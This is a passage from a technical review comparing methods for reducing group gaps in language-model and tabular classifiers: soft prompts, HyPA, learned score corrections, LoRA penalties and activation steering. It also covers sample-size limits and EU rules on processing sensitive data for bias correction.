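$$n = 2 \times 0.05 \times 0.95 \times \left(\frac{1.96}{0.01}\right)^2 \approx 3{,}650$$

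Halving the margin of error would take four times as many.

Comments about small groups are hard to collect in these numbers. In the version of Civil Comments used in *When Prompts Interact* (Sheng, Tan and colleagues, 2026), 3.4% of the comments mention Black people. At that rate, an operator would have to label more than 107,000 random comments to find 3,650 harmless ones that mention Black people. A random set of 452 comments would contain about 15 that mention Black people, toxic or not. Searching for group words first would save a lot of reading but miss comments that refer to the group indirectly.

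False negative rates are even harder to compare. If a filter misses about 40% of toxic comments, measuring the difference between two groups to within one percentage point requires about 18,400 toxic comments per group. The whole dataset has only about 15,300 comments that mention Black people, toxic and harmless combined.

Parity ratios are also imprecise in samples of the size that Cherepanova and colleagues used for their income classifiers. Take 1,000 Adult records, of which 667 are men and 333 women, and a classifier that gives the positive label to 25% of the men and 22.5% of the women. The ratio is 0.9, and its standard error is roughly

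$$0.9 \times \sqrt{\frac{1-0.225}{333 \times 0.225} + \frac{1-0.25}{667 \times 0.25}} \approx 0.11$$

The ratio always divides the lower rate by the higher, so chance differences in either direction reduce it. A classifier with equal rates of 25% would score about 0.91 on average in samples of this size. A classifier with a true ratio of 0.8 would score 0.9 or more about one time in six, and choosing the best of several prompts on the same records makes an inflated score more likely. Reducing the standard error to 0.02 would require about 30,000 records.

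### Obtaining group labels

Research datasets come with group labels, but a lender may never have asked its customers about their religion or ethnic origin. Collecting this information can also be legally difficult. In the European Union, the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Article 4a* allows organisations to process sensitive personal data "exceptionally" to detect and correct bias, where this is strictly necessary. An organisation that relies on the article must meet six conditions:

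- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, can't do the job effectively.
- The organisation limits re-use of the data by technical means and applies state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation.
- It strictly controls and documents who has access.
- It doesn't pass the data to other parties or let them see it.
- It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
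- It records why it needed the sensitive data and why other data wouldn't do.

This wording replaced a rule that covered only providers of high-risk systems, which face extra requirements under the Act. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) deleted that rule in July 2026 and extended the permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems and models. According to its preamble, bias can also come from how an organisation uses a system, such as a tool that assesses applications for permits and licences. For the newly covered organisations, the article "does not create any obligation to conduct such bias detection and correction".

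Sensitive data here includes racial or ethnic origin, religious beliefs, health and sexual orientation, but not sex or age. A lender that wants to equalise approval rates for men and women therefore doesn't need this exception, although ordinary data protection law still applies. Labels for the groups a comment mentions may often not count as sensitive data either, because they describe the text and not a person. But this won't always hold, because a comment can reveal its author's religion.

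Three of the conditions could affect how an operator trains a prompt. One is that other data must be inadequate, so the operator may have to explain why a method based on word lists wouldn't be enough. The ban on sharing could be a problem for a company that rents its model, since training a soft prompt requires access to the weights. The operator must also delete the group labels, so it would need new ones to check the prompt after the model or the population changes.

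The amendment was controversial. The National Law Review reports that two EU data protection bodies recommended in January 2026 that the use of sensitive data continue to be allowed only when strictly necessary, with a clearly limited scope and robust safeguards. *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, lists such data among the areas where the final text "weakens or complicates safeguards".

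### Moving a prompt to another model

Zhang and colleagues tuned prompts on one classifier and attached them to another trained from a different random seed. The trade-off between fairness and accuracy was similar on both, though they show this only in charts. They suggest that a customer who can't see a model's weights could train a prompt on a substitute, and that an operator could keep an old prompt after updating the model with new data.

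The test gives only limited support for either use. Both classifiers started from the same pretrained network and learned from the same data, so they were probably more alike than a customer's substitute and a commercial model would be. The experiment also didn't include an update with new data.

A soft prompt trained for one language model often can't be used with another. Vectors trained for BERT have 768 numbers each, so they don't fit a model whose vectors have 4,096. Even if the sizes match, the same numbers may mean different things in the two models. A prompt made of real words avoids this problem, but Zhang and colleagues don't report testing theirs on another language model.

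For images, they did change both the architecture and the task. Their prompts are coloured patches or borders added to a photograph. They trained these to reduce the gap between men and women when a network called ResNet-18 recognises hair colour, then used them with ResNet-20, which recognised smiles instead. The prompts still made the classifier fairer, but accuracy fell more than in the original setting. Different image networks can all take the same pixels as input, so this kind of transfer is easier for images than for soft prompts in text.

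Zhang and colleagues also trained image prompts for a model when they could see only its inputs and outputs. Training a prompt without access to the model's weights means estimating the gradient by making small changes to the prompt and observing how the output changes. With a limit of 30 queries, the prompts improved fairness but reduced accuracy considerably. More queries might help, because even a five-vector prompt for BERT contains 3,840 numbers, and 30 queries would give only a rough idea of which way to change them.

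### When the link between group and label changes

Sheng and colleagues test soft prompts under a confounding shift, in which the relationship between group and label differs between training and use. For example, comments that mention Black people might usually be toxic in the training data but usually harmless on the operator's site. A classifier that learned to treat the mention as evidence of toxicity would make many mistakes there.

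Their method, HyPA, has no fairness penalty. It combines two pieces of training by simple arithmetic:

1. Train an ordinary soft prompt for the task, with the model frozen.
2. Starting from that prompt, find the change $\tau$ that would make the model predict the group instead of the label.
3. Add a multiple of this change to the task prompt:

$$P_{\text{final}} = P_{\text{task}} + c\,\tau$$

The multiplier $c$ can be negative, which subtracts the change. Moving the prompt along $\tau$ in the right direction is meant to cancel its reliance on the group and leave the rest of the task intact. For step 2, Sheng and colleagues replace the model with a straight-line approximation around the task prompt, so that doubling the change to the prompt doubles the change in the output. This should keep the group's effect more separate from the task and make adding and subtracting it more predictable.

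The experiments use sampling to control how strongly group is linked to label. The two groups are the same size and half of all examples have the positive label, but that label applies to 83% of one group and 17% of the other. The hardest test swaps these percentages between the groups. The main experiments use GPT-2, a small 2019 model with 124 million parameters, and prompts of 100 vectors.

The table gives scores on the reversed test, averaged over five seeds. The measure is the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect classifier and about 0.5 for guessing. "Plain" is the same arithmetic without the straight-line approximation, and with both prompts trained from the same starting point:

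| Task | Groups | Positive label rarer in group 1: plain | HyPA | Positive label commoner in group 1: plain | HyPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity (Civil Comments) | Comment mentions Black people or not | 0.534 | 0.788 | 0.706 | 0.751 |
| Discharge or death (hospital notes) | Patient's sex | 0.413 | 0.443 | 0.451 | 0.509 |
| Hate speech | Source of the text | 0.453 | 0.656 | 0.497 | 0.532 |
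| Drug abuse (clinical notes) | Hospital | 0.864 | 0.919 | 0.581 | 0.654 |
| Sentiment (Amazon reviews) | Clothing or other products | 0.951 | 0.967 | 0.957 | 0.978 |

HyPA beat the plain version in all ten comparisons. A third version, which uses the approximation for both prompts, beat HyPA in four of the ten but usually did worse on the task overall.

Only the first two tasks involve demographic groups, and on the hospital notes every method was close to guessing or worse, so Civil Comments is the main evidence on fairness. The gain there was largest when comments mentioning Black people were mostly harmless in the training data. When those comments were mostly harmful, the score rose by only 0.045. This second case is closer to the usual worry in moderation, that a filter learns to treat a mention of the group as abuse.

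Sheng and colleagues also compared the groups' false positive and true positive rates on the reversed test. The gaps were smaller with HyPA than with either alternative on all five datasets, but the paper reports these results only in a chart. The main comparison leaves out an ordinary task prompt with nothing added or subtracted, so it doesn't show how much of the robustness comes from the arithmetic.

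The gains may not carry over to larger models. On the drug abuse and hate speech tasks, HyPA raised the average score from 0.807 to 0.845 for a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, but left it at about 0.91 for one with 8 billion. Sheng and colleagues used the same prompt length for every model size, which may partly explain the difference. The larger model also scored much higher without HyPA, so it had less room to improve.

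Choosing $c$ is also difficult because the operator doesn't know how the population will change. Sheng and colleagues choose the value that gives the best result for the worse-off group on validation data that resemble the training data. In one setting, choosing $c$ on the test data instead raised the average score from 0.75 to 0.78. The method also needs a group label for every training text.

### New populations

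Whether a fairness prompt still works on a new population depends partly on how that population differs from the original one. Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, show that a change in the groups' sizes does not by itself make a classifier less fair. If a classifier gives the positive label to 25% of men and 25% of women, it will still do so in a place with twice as many women, as long as the men and women there resemble those in the original data. Their proof covers any fixed classifier, including one with a soft prompt.

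A classifier that satisfies parity in one state can violate it in another if the share of high earners differs within a group. Suppose a classifier correctly identifies 80% of high earners and mislabels 10% of everyone else, for both men and women. If 20% of each group are high earners, it labels 24% of both men and women positive. In another state, 30% of men and 20% of women are high earners. If the classifier's error rates stay the same, it labels 31% of men and 24% of women positive, so the parity ratio falls from 1 to 0.77 while equalized odds still holds. The error rates can also change if the records of high earners look different in the new state.

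The ACS census data cover all 50 states over several years, so they allow direct tests of whether a classifier stays fair in a new place or year. Ding and colleagues trained income classifiers on data from one state, using methods that enforce demographic parity, and tested them in another. The results were unpredictable. Changes over time did much less damage, and the fairness measures were more stable than accuracy. An operator therefore has more reason to retest a classifier after moving it to a new region than after using it in the same region for a few years.

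Race may be a harder test than sex. *Context matters for fairness* (2022), a case study of income prediction, found that the racial mix varies far more between states than the balance of sexes or ages does. White people are the largest group in every state except Hawaii, where about 71% of people fall into the study's "Other" category. Training with a penalty on one state's data might therefore include too few members of a group that is common in another state.

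Some methods prepare for such changes during training. *Dr. FERMI* (2023) trained classifiers on data from one state at a time (California, Texas, Utah or Virginia) and tested them on all 50. Its method, which trains against a range of possible shifts, gave better combinations of accuracy and equal opportunity across the states than the alternatives tested. *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (2022) instead derives limits on how much a fairness gap can grow when a population changes by a known amount. The limits held approximately for shifts between states and from 2014 to 2018, but an operator can use them only after estimating how much the population has changed.

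All of these state-by-state tests used conventional classifiers. No one appears to have trained a soft prompt for fairness in one state and tested it in another. Such a test would take little compute, since Cherepanova and colleagues trained their health coverage prompts on New York records and could run them on Texas records without further training. The closest result comes from Agarwal and colleagues, who reused a debiasing prompt on a second hate speech dataset and saw no change in the main gap, but they also retrained the model's weights.

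### Intersecting groups

Equal rates for men and women, and for Black and white people, don't guarantee equal rates for Black women. Suppose a filter wrongly flags these shares of harmless comments, with equally many comments in each cell:

| | About women | About men | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| About Black people | 8% | 2% | 5% |
| About white people | 2% | 8% | 5% |
| Average | 5% | 5% | |

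The filter wrongly removes comments about Black women four times as often as comments about white women, but testing for sex alone or race alone would show no gap. A penalty computed separately for sex and race would also be zero.

The main soft-prompt experiments on classifiers couldn't detect this pattern. Cherepanova and colleagues measured only sex, and Sheng and colleagues divided each dataset into two groups. Zhang and colleagues covered several attributes, but their bias score doesn't measure combinations of them.

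The shortage of data would be worse when training a prompt to close such gaps. If a third of the people in a dataset are women and a tenth of those women are Black, 1,000 records include about 33 Black women. If their positive rate is near 25%, its standard error is about 7.5 percentage points. A training batch of 50 would contain one or two Black women on average, and some batches would have none. The penalty would therefore be mostly noise unless the operator sampled the group more heavily.

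## Comparisons with other ways of reducing group gaps

Training a soft prompt requires more access to the model than most other ways of narrowing a group gap. An operator who can train one could also retrain the model's weights, fit a small classifier to its internal state or adjust its scores afterwards, so soft prompts are worth using only if they give better results or use fewer resources. Few studies compare them directly with the alternatives, and the broadest comparisons of fairness methods leave them out.

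### What each method needs from the model

The methods need four levels of access:

- Soft prompts, prefix tuning, adapters, LoRA and full retraining need gradients, and so access to the model's weights.
- A small classifier trained on the model's last layer needs to read internal states but not to change anything. Activation steering, which adds a fixed vector inside the model, needs to read them and write to them.
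- Post-processing usually needs token probabilities, such as those of "Yes" and "No".
- Written instructions and chosen examples can work with the model's answers alone.

Most closed commercial models don't provide gradients or accept the vector input that a soft prompt needs, and they may also limit access to token probabilities. When Xian and colleagues used GPT-4o, its interface returned probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens, so they assigned a very low score to any missing label. If a service returns no probabilities, they suggest sampling several answers or prompting the model for a confidence rating.

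### Fairness penalties outside the language model

In *Inducing Group Fairness in Prompt-Based Language Model Decisions*, presented at an ICLR workshop in 2025, Atwood and colleagues compared methods from the last three levels. They used the Civil Comments dataset and PaLM 2 S, a smaller version of a 2023 Google model. They did not test soft prompts, but listed prompt tuning and LoRA among the methods left for later work.

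A comment counted as toxic if at least one rater thought so, which means that every rater considered the "harmless" comments harmless. The table gives false positive rates before any treatment, divided by the rate for the majority group in the same category. For religion, that group is Christians:

| Comments that mention | "Yes"/"No" classifier | Classifier on the internal state |
|---|---|---|
| Muslims | 1.89 | 2.24 |
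| Jews | 1.48 | 1.71 |
| Transgender people | 1.24 | 1.63 |
| Black people | 1.06 | 0.90 |
| Gay or lesbian people | 0.90 | 1.13 |
| Asian people | 0.95 | 0.36 |

The second classifier was better at detecting toxicity but had wider gaps for Muslims and Jews. For Black people and for gay or lesbian people, the gap reversed. Both classifiers use the same frozen model, so part of each gap comes from how the classifier turns the model's output into a decision.

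Atwood and colleagues first tried adding an appeal to the written prompt. One version asked the model to be as fair as possible, another to be fair about comments on religion, and a third to be fair about comments that mention Judaism or Jewish people. On the "Yes"/"No" classifier, these appeals either left the ratio high or lowered it but also reduced accuracy. The size of the effect is unclear. The paper reports that after the appeals, the false positive rates for Muslims and Jews were about 40% above the rate for Christians. That would be a real improvement for Muslims, but the paper concludes that the appeals had little or no impact. Three handwritten appeals are also a small sample. Written appeals also lack a setting, like the penalty weight, that an operator can adjust.

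Training the classifier on the internal state with the MinDiff penalty gave the best results. This takes little compute because it trains only a logistic regression. An operator can run each comment through the language model once, store the activations and reuse them for every penalty weight. Soft prompt tuning has to run the whole model again at every step, since changing the prompt changes the activations.

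The post-processing method trains a small separate model to correct the classifier's scores. For a comment $x$, the correction $c(x)$ changes the log-odds of toxicity:

$$\text{new log-odds}(x) = \text{old log-odds}(x) + c(x)$$

For example, a correction of −0.5 lowers a toxicity probability of 0.31 to 0.21. The training loss has one term that keeps the new probabilities close to the old ones and another that applies MinDiff to harmless comments. After training, the correction can be applied without identifying which group a comment mentions.

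Post-processing improved fairness without much loss of performance, though on the internal-state classifier it generally did worse than the direct penalty. It worked almost as well when the correction model used a small, older text model to represent the comments instead of PaLM 2's activations, so an operator could use it with access to only the language model's scores. When Atwood and colleagues trained a correction on PaLM 2 S and applied it to the larger PaLM 2 L, it still improved fairness, but with a larger loss of performance. A soft prompt would be harder to transfer between models.

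The study reports these trade-offs only in charts, for one family of models and one dataset. It doesn't test a trained remedy inside the "Yes"/"No" classifier, where a soft prompt would fit. Training a soft prompt with the same MinDiff penalty would show whether access to gradients gives better results than correcting the scores afterwards.

### Fair classifiers from a closed model's probabilities

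Xian and colleagues use a closed model as a source of a few informative numbers and train a fair classifier on those. With income as the label and sex as the group, their method works as follows:

1. They write one question about the label ("What is the annual income of the following individual?") and one about the group for each possible label. The latter ask for the person's sex, supposing that the income is above $50,000 and then that it is below.
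2. They put each record into the questions and collect the model's probabilities. Suppose it gives a 30% chance of a high income, a 20% chance that the person is a woman if the income is high, and 40% if it is low.
3. They multiply these to get four numbers: 0.06 for a high-earning woman, 0.24 for a high-earning man, 0.28 for a low-earning woman and 0.42 for a low-earning man.
4. They refit the four numbers to the true labels and groups with logistic regression, which corrects for a model that is systematically over- or underconfident.
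5. They train a small classifier on the corrected numbers, using a conventional fairness method.

The group questions matter because, in theory, the most accurate classifier that satisfies a fairness rule depends only on the probabilities of each label and group. Such a classifier might label a person a high earner if the probability of a high income plus 0.2 times the probability of being a woman exceeds 0.5. Someone with a 45% chance of a high income would then be labeled a high earner if the model's probability that the person is a woman is 90% (0.63), but not if it is 10% (0.47). Nobody has to reveal their sex, but the classifier acts on a guess about it, which an operator may find hard to justify.

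They tested the method with GPT-4o and three open models on five datasets: Adult, ACS Income, BiasBios, Civil Comments and COMPAS, a set of criminal defendants' records used to predict reoffending. They removed sex and race from the tabular records, whereas the records in Cherepanova and colleagues' soft-prompt experiments include sex. They also used validation data to choose classifiers and separate test data to evaluate them, so their fairness results are more trustworthy than the soft-prompt ones.

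Each score summarizes a whole trade-off curve, and a classifier that always gives the most common answer scores 0. The method worked with all four models, and for the open ones it scored higher than fair classifiers trained on the models' internal states. This seems to contradict the good results for internal states on PaLM 2, but the amount of data may explain the difference. On Adult, the method learns from four numbers per person, compared with 97 for the original table and 4,096 for the internal state of Llama 3.1 8B. A classifier with 4,096 inputs and only 2,000 training records can easily overfit.

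Results from training on 100 to 20,000 Adult records support this explanation. With fewer than 1,000 records, the four numbers gave the best results. Classifiers trained on the original table did best with somewhat more data, and those trained on internal states overtook them with the most data. However, every run also used 5,000 labelled records for validation, so the smallest training sets understate how much labelling the method needs.

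Leaving out the group questions usually made the results worse, but not on COMPAS, BiasBios or Civil Comments. On COMPAS, the model's answers predicted race poorly, with a balanced accuracy of 66%. On BiasBios, the probabilities for 28 occupations already predicted a person's sex with a balanced accuracy of 88%, so asking about it added little.

The comparison doesn't include soft prompts, but the three open models support them, so a direct test is possible. It would be most informative with about 1,000 records, roughly the number that Cherepanova and colleagues used to train their soft prompts.

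### Conventional methods on tabular data

An operator whose data start out as a table may not need a language model. Li and colleagues compared eight conventional fairness methods, each used with four ordinary types of model, against eight ways of choosing the 16 examples in a written prompt for GPT-4o mini. The tasks were predicting income on Adult, reoffending on COMPAS, and credit card default in a set of 30,000 customers, each with two group attributes.

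These are averages over the eight methods on four of the six tasks. The gap is the difference in positive prediction rates, in percentage points:

| Task and attribute | Conventional: accuracy | Gap | Prompts with examples: accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 83.4% | 10.8 | 78.5% | 15.4 |
| COMPAS, sex | 64.4% | 12.7 | 61.4% | 13.1 |
| COMPAS, race | 64.0% | 11.6 | 59.0% | 38.9 |
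| Credit, sex | 81.0% | 1.2 | 66.9% | 3.7 |

Across all six tasks, the conventional methods cut this gap by 48% relative to the prompts and were 11% more accurate. They did significantly better in 13 of 18 fairness comparisons and 20 of 24 performance comparisons.

The prompts performed less consistently than their averages suggest. One method used equal numbers of examples from each group and with each label. On COMPAS, it reduced the gap between men and women to 1.5 points, smaller than any conventional method achieved, with 64.0% accuracy. But it left a gap of 55 points between racial groups.

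Newer language models did not help when Li and colleagues repeated the Adult tests with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-Max-Thinking. For sex, the average gap was 21.0 points, wider than GPT-4o mini's, and the average accuracy was 76.6%, about what a classifier would get by always answering "no".

They also found that earlier studies of prompts looked more promising partly because those studies used test sets with equal numbers of people from each group and with each label. On Adult, the average gap between men and women was 7.4 points on a balanced test set and 16.2 on a random one. Men and women in a balanced set are equally likely to be high earners, so a fairly accurate classifier comes close to parity even with no attempt to reduce the gap.

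None of the eight prompt methods trains a soft prompt, so the results don't show that conventional methods beat soft prompts. The Adult dataset allows a rough comparison. Reject option, a conventional method, was 77.6% accurate with a gap of 3.6 points. If 24% of people are high earners, its published scores imply that it labelled about 36% of people as high earners, giving a parity ratio of about 0.9. In Cherepanova and colleagues' study, soft-prompted Mistral was 75% accurate with the same ratio, and soft-prompted Llama was 73% accurate with a ratio of 0.94. Reject option was a few points more accurate, but it learned from tens of thousands of true labels, while the soft prompts used 1,000 pseudo-labels. It also needs data on each person's sex when it makes a decision. The two studies used different samples and features too, so this comparison can't settle which method is better.

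Fine-tuning the language model on all the data closed most of its gap with conventional methods. Li and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5-7B, with and without first adjusting the training data for fairness. The fine-tuned models were significantly better than conventional methods in 9 of 24 performance comparisons but in none of the 18 fairness comparisons. Each run cost about $8 and took about an hour. Cherepanova and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on resampled data did little to improve group fairness.

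After one adjustment to its training data, GPT-4o mini was one of the fairest fine-tuned models, with a gap of 1.7 points between men and women on Adult and 78.7% accuracy. But it was close to useless, because its published scores imply that it identified only about one in six high earners.

### LoRA with a fairness penalty

LoRA is the obvious alternative for an operator who has access to gradients. Taraghi and colleagues found that ordinary LoRA and IA³ damaged chatbots less than prompt tuning did, and adapters did better than soft prompts on Xie and Lukasiewicz's stereotype tests, but neither study included a penalty on group gaps in training. Gu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used such a penalty in *Fairness-Aware Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Medical Glaucoma Diagnosis*, where they trained LoRA modules for a 7-billion-parameter model that diagnoses glaucoma from photographs.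 These modules have about 20 million parameters, roughly 100 times as many as the soft prompts for Llama.

They measured the largest difference in accuracy between Hispanic patients, non-Hispanic patients and patients of unknown ethnicity:

| Training | Overall accuracy | Largest accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 53.50% | 3.80 points |
| Penalty, λ = 0.1 | 53.75% | 2.10 points |
| Penalty, λ = 0.5 | 53.55% | 6.04 points |
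| Penalty, λ = 1.0 | 53.35% | 2.01 points |
| More weight on smaller groups, no penalty | 53.15% | 1.17 points |

Gu and colleagues present the last row as a 69% reduction in the gap, but that figure is based on very few patients. The published percentages imply that the test set had 76 Hispanic patients, and that the gap shrank because the model diagnosed 41 of them correctly instead of 43. The group with the lowest accuracy did no better than before. All the models were barely more accurate than random guessing, and each result comes from a single run.

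Small batches may partly explain the penalty's uneven effect. Each batch had only two patients, so none could include all three groups, and most would include only non-Hispanic patients. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether a fairness penalty works better with LoRA than with a soft prompt. Training both with the same penalty, data and batch size would be a much better test.

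### Steering the model's internal state

Activation steering adds a fixed vector to a frozen model's internal state while it processes an input. Petrov and colleagues showed that a prefix adds a vector with a fixed direction to an attention layer's output, so a soft prompt can have a similar effect. Steering adds its vector directly, without weakening the information from the text, and needs no gradients.

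*A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran, 2026) tests activation steering on TabPFN v2, a transformer for tabular data, not a language model. The method changes the race in a record, compares the model's internal states for the two versions, and uses the difference as the steering vector. One variant changes only race. In another, a language model also changes any features it classifies as affected by race.

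They measured the average change in predicted probability between the two versions of a record. They tested four vectors on COMPAS and on a model of urinary infections in young children, and steering significantly reduced the change in seven of eight cases. A vector from the infection data that changed only race reduced it by 0.154 on those data but lowered accuracy by 5.5 percentage points. A vector from COMPAS that used the language model's edits reduced it by 0.046 on COMPAS with no significant loss of accuracy. In the eighth case, a vector from COMPAS that changed only race increased the change by 0.165 on COMPAS.

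Anderson and colleagues steered the layer that seemed to matter most for race, but disabling that layer reduced the effect of race by only 1.6%, so it isn't clear why adding a vector there works as well as it does. They report equalized odds gaps only before steering (0.17 for infections and 0.32 for COMPAS). As with swapped group words, a prediction can stop responding to the race column while the gap between groups remains.

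### Which comparisons exist

The last column of the table shows whether a study has directly compared each method with a soft prompt trained to reduce bias. "No" means none of the studies described here has done so. The two methods with the weakest evidence, LoRA with a penalty and activation steering, have also not been compared directly with any other method in the table.

| Method | Access | Data | Computation | Control over the trade-off | Evidence | Compared with a soft prompt? |
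|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft prompt with a penalty | Gradients and vector input | Group labels, plus true labels or pseudo-labels | About 120 GPU hours per model and dataset for 7–8 billion parameters | Penalty weight, with uneven effects | Promising on BERT, weaker on census and credit records | |
| Retraining all weights with an adversary | Gradients and permission to change the weights | Group and true labels | High for large models | Penalty weight, can fail suddenly | Zhang and colleagues, on BERT | Yes, but at few penalty weights |
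| LoRA with a penalty | Gradients | Group and true labels | About 2.5 hours per run on 7,000 images | Penalty weight, erratic | Gu and colleagues, near-chance accuracy | No |
| Adapters trained on swapped text | Gradients | Word list | Moderate | Little | Better stereotype scores, no clear effect on group gaps | Yes, but not with a penalty on group gaps |
| Penalised classifier on the internal state | Read internal states | Group and true labels | Low after one pass through the model | Penalty weight | Best trade-off on PaLM 2 | No |
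| Activation steering | Read and change internal states | Altered copies of records, plus true labels to set the strength | Low | Steering strength, can backfire | Anderson and colleagues, not on a language model | No |
| Learned correction to the scores | Token probabilities | Group labels and known harmless comments | Low | Penalty weight | Good on PaLM 2, partly transfers to a larger model | No, only older post-processing methods on BERT |
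| Fair classifier on label and group probabilities | Token probabilities | Group and true labels | A few queries per case | Penalty weight or permitted gap | Xian and colleagues, five datasets and four models | No |
| Written instructions | Answers | None, or group labels and some true labels for a search | Low, or about 35 GPU hours for a search | Little | Inconsistent | Yes, on census and credit records |
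| Chosen examples | Answers | Group labels, including at prediction time | Longer queries | Share of positive examples | Good in one study, erratic in another | Yes, on census and credit records |
| Self-refinement | Answers | Group labels at prediction time | Larger model and longer answers | Permitted gap | Mixed | No, tested on larger models |
| Conventional model on the original table | No language model | Group and true labels | Very low | Depends on the method | Li and colleagues, six tasks | Only decision trees trained on 50 records, at unequal parity |
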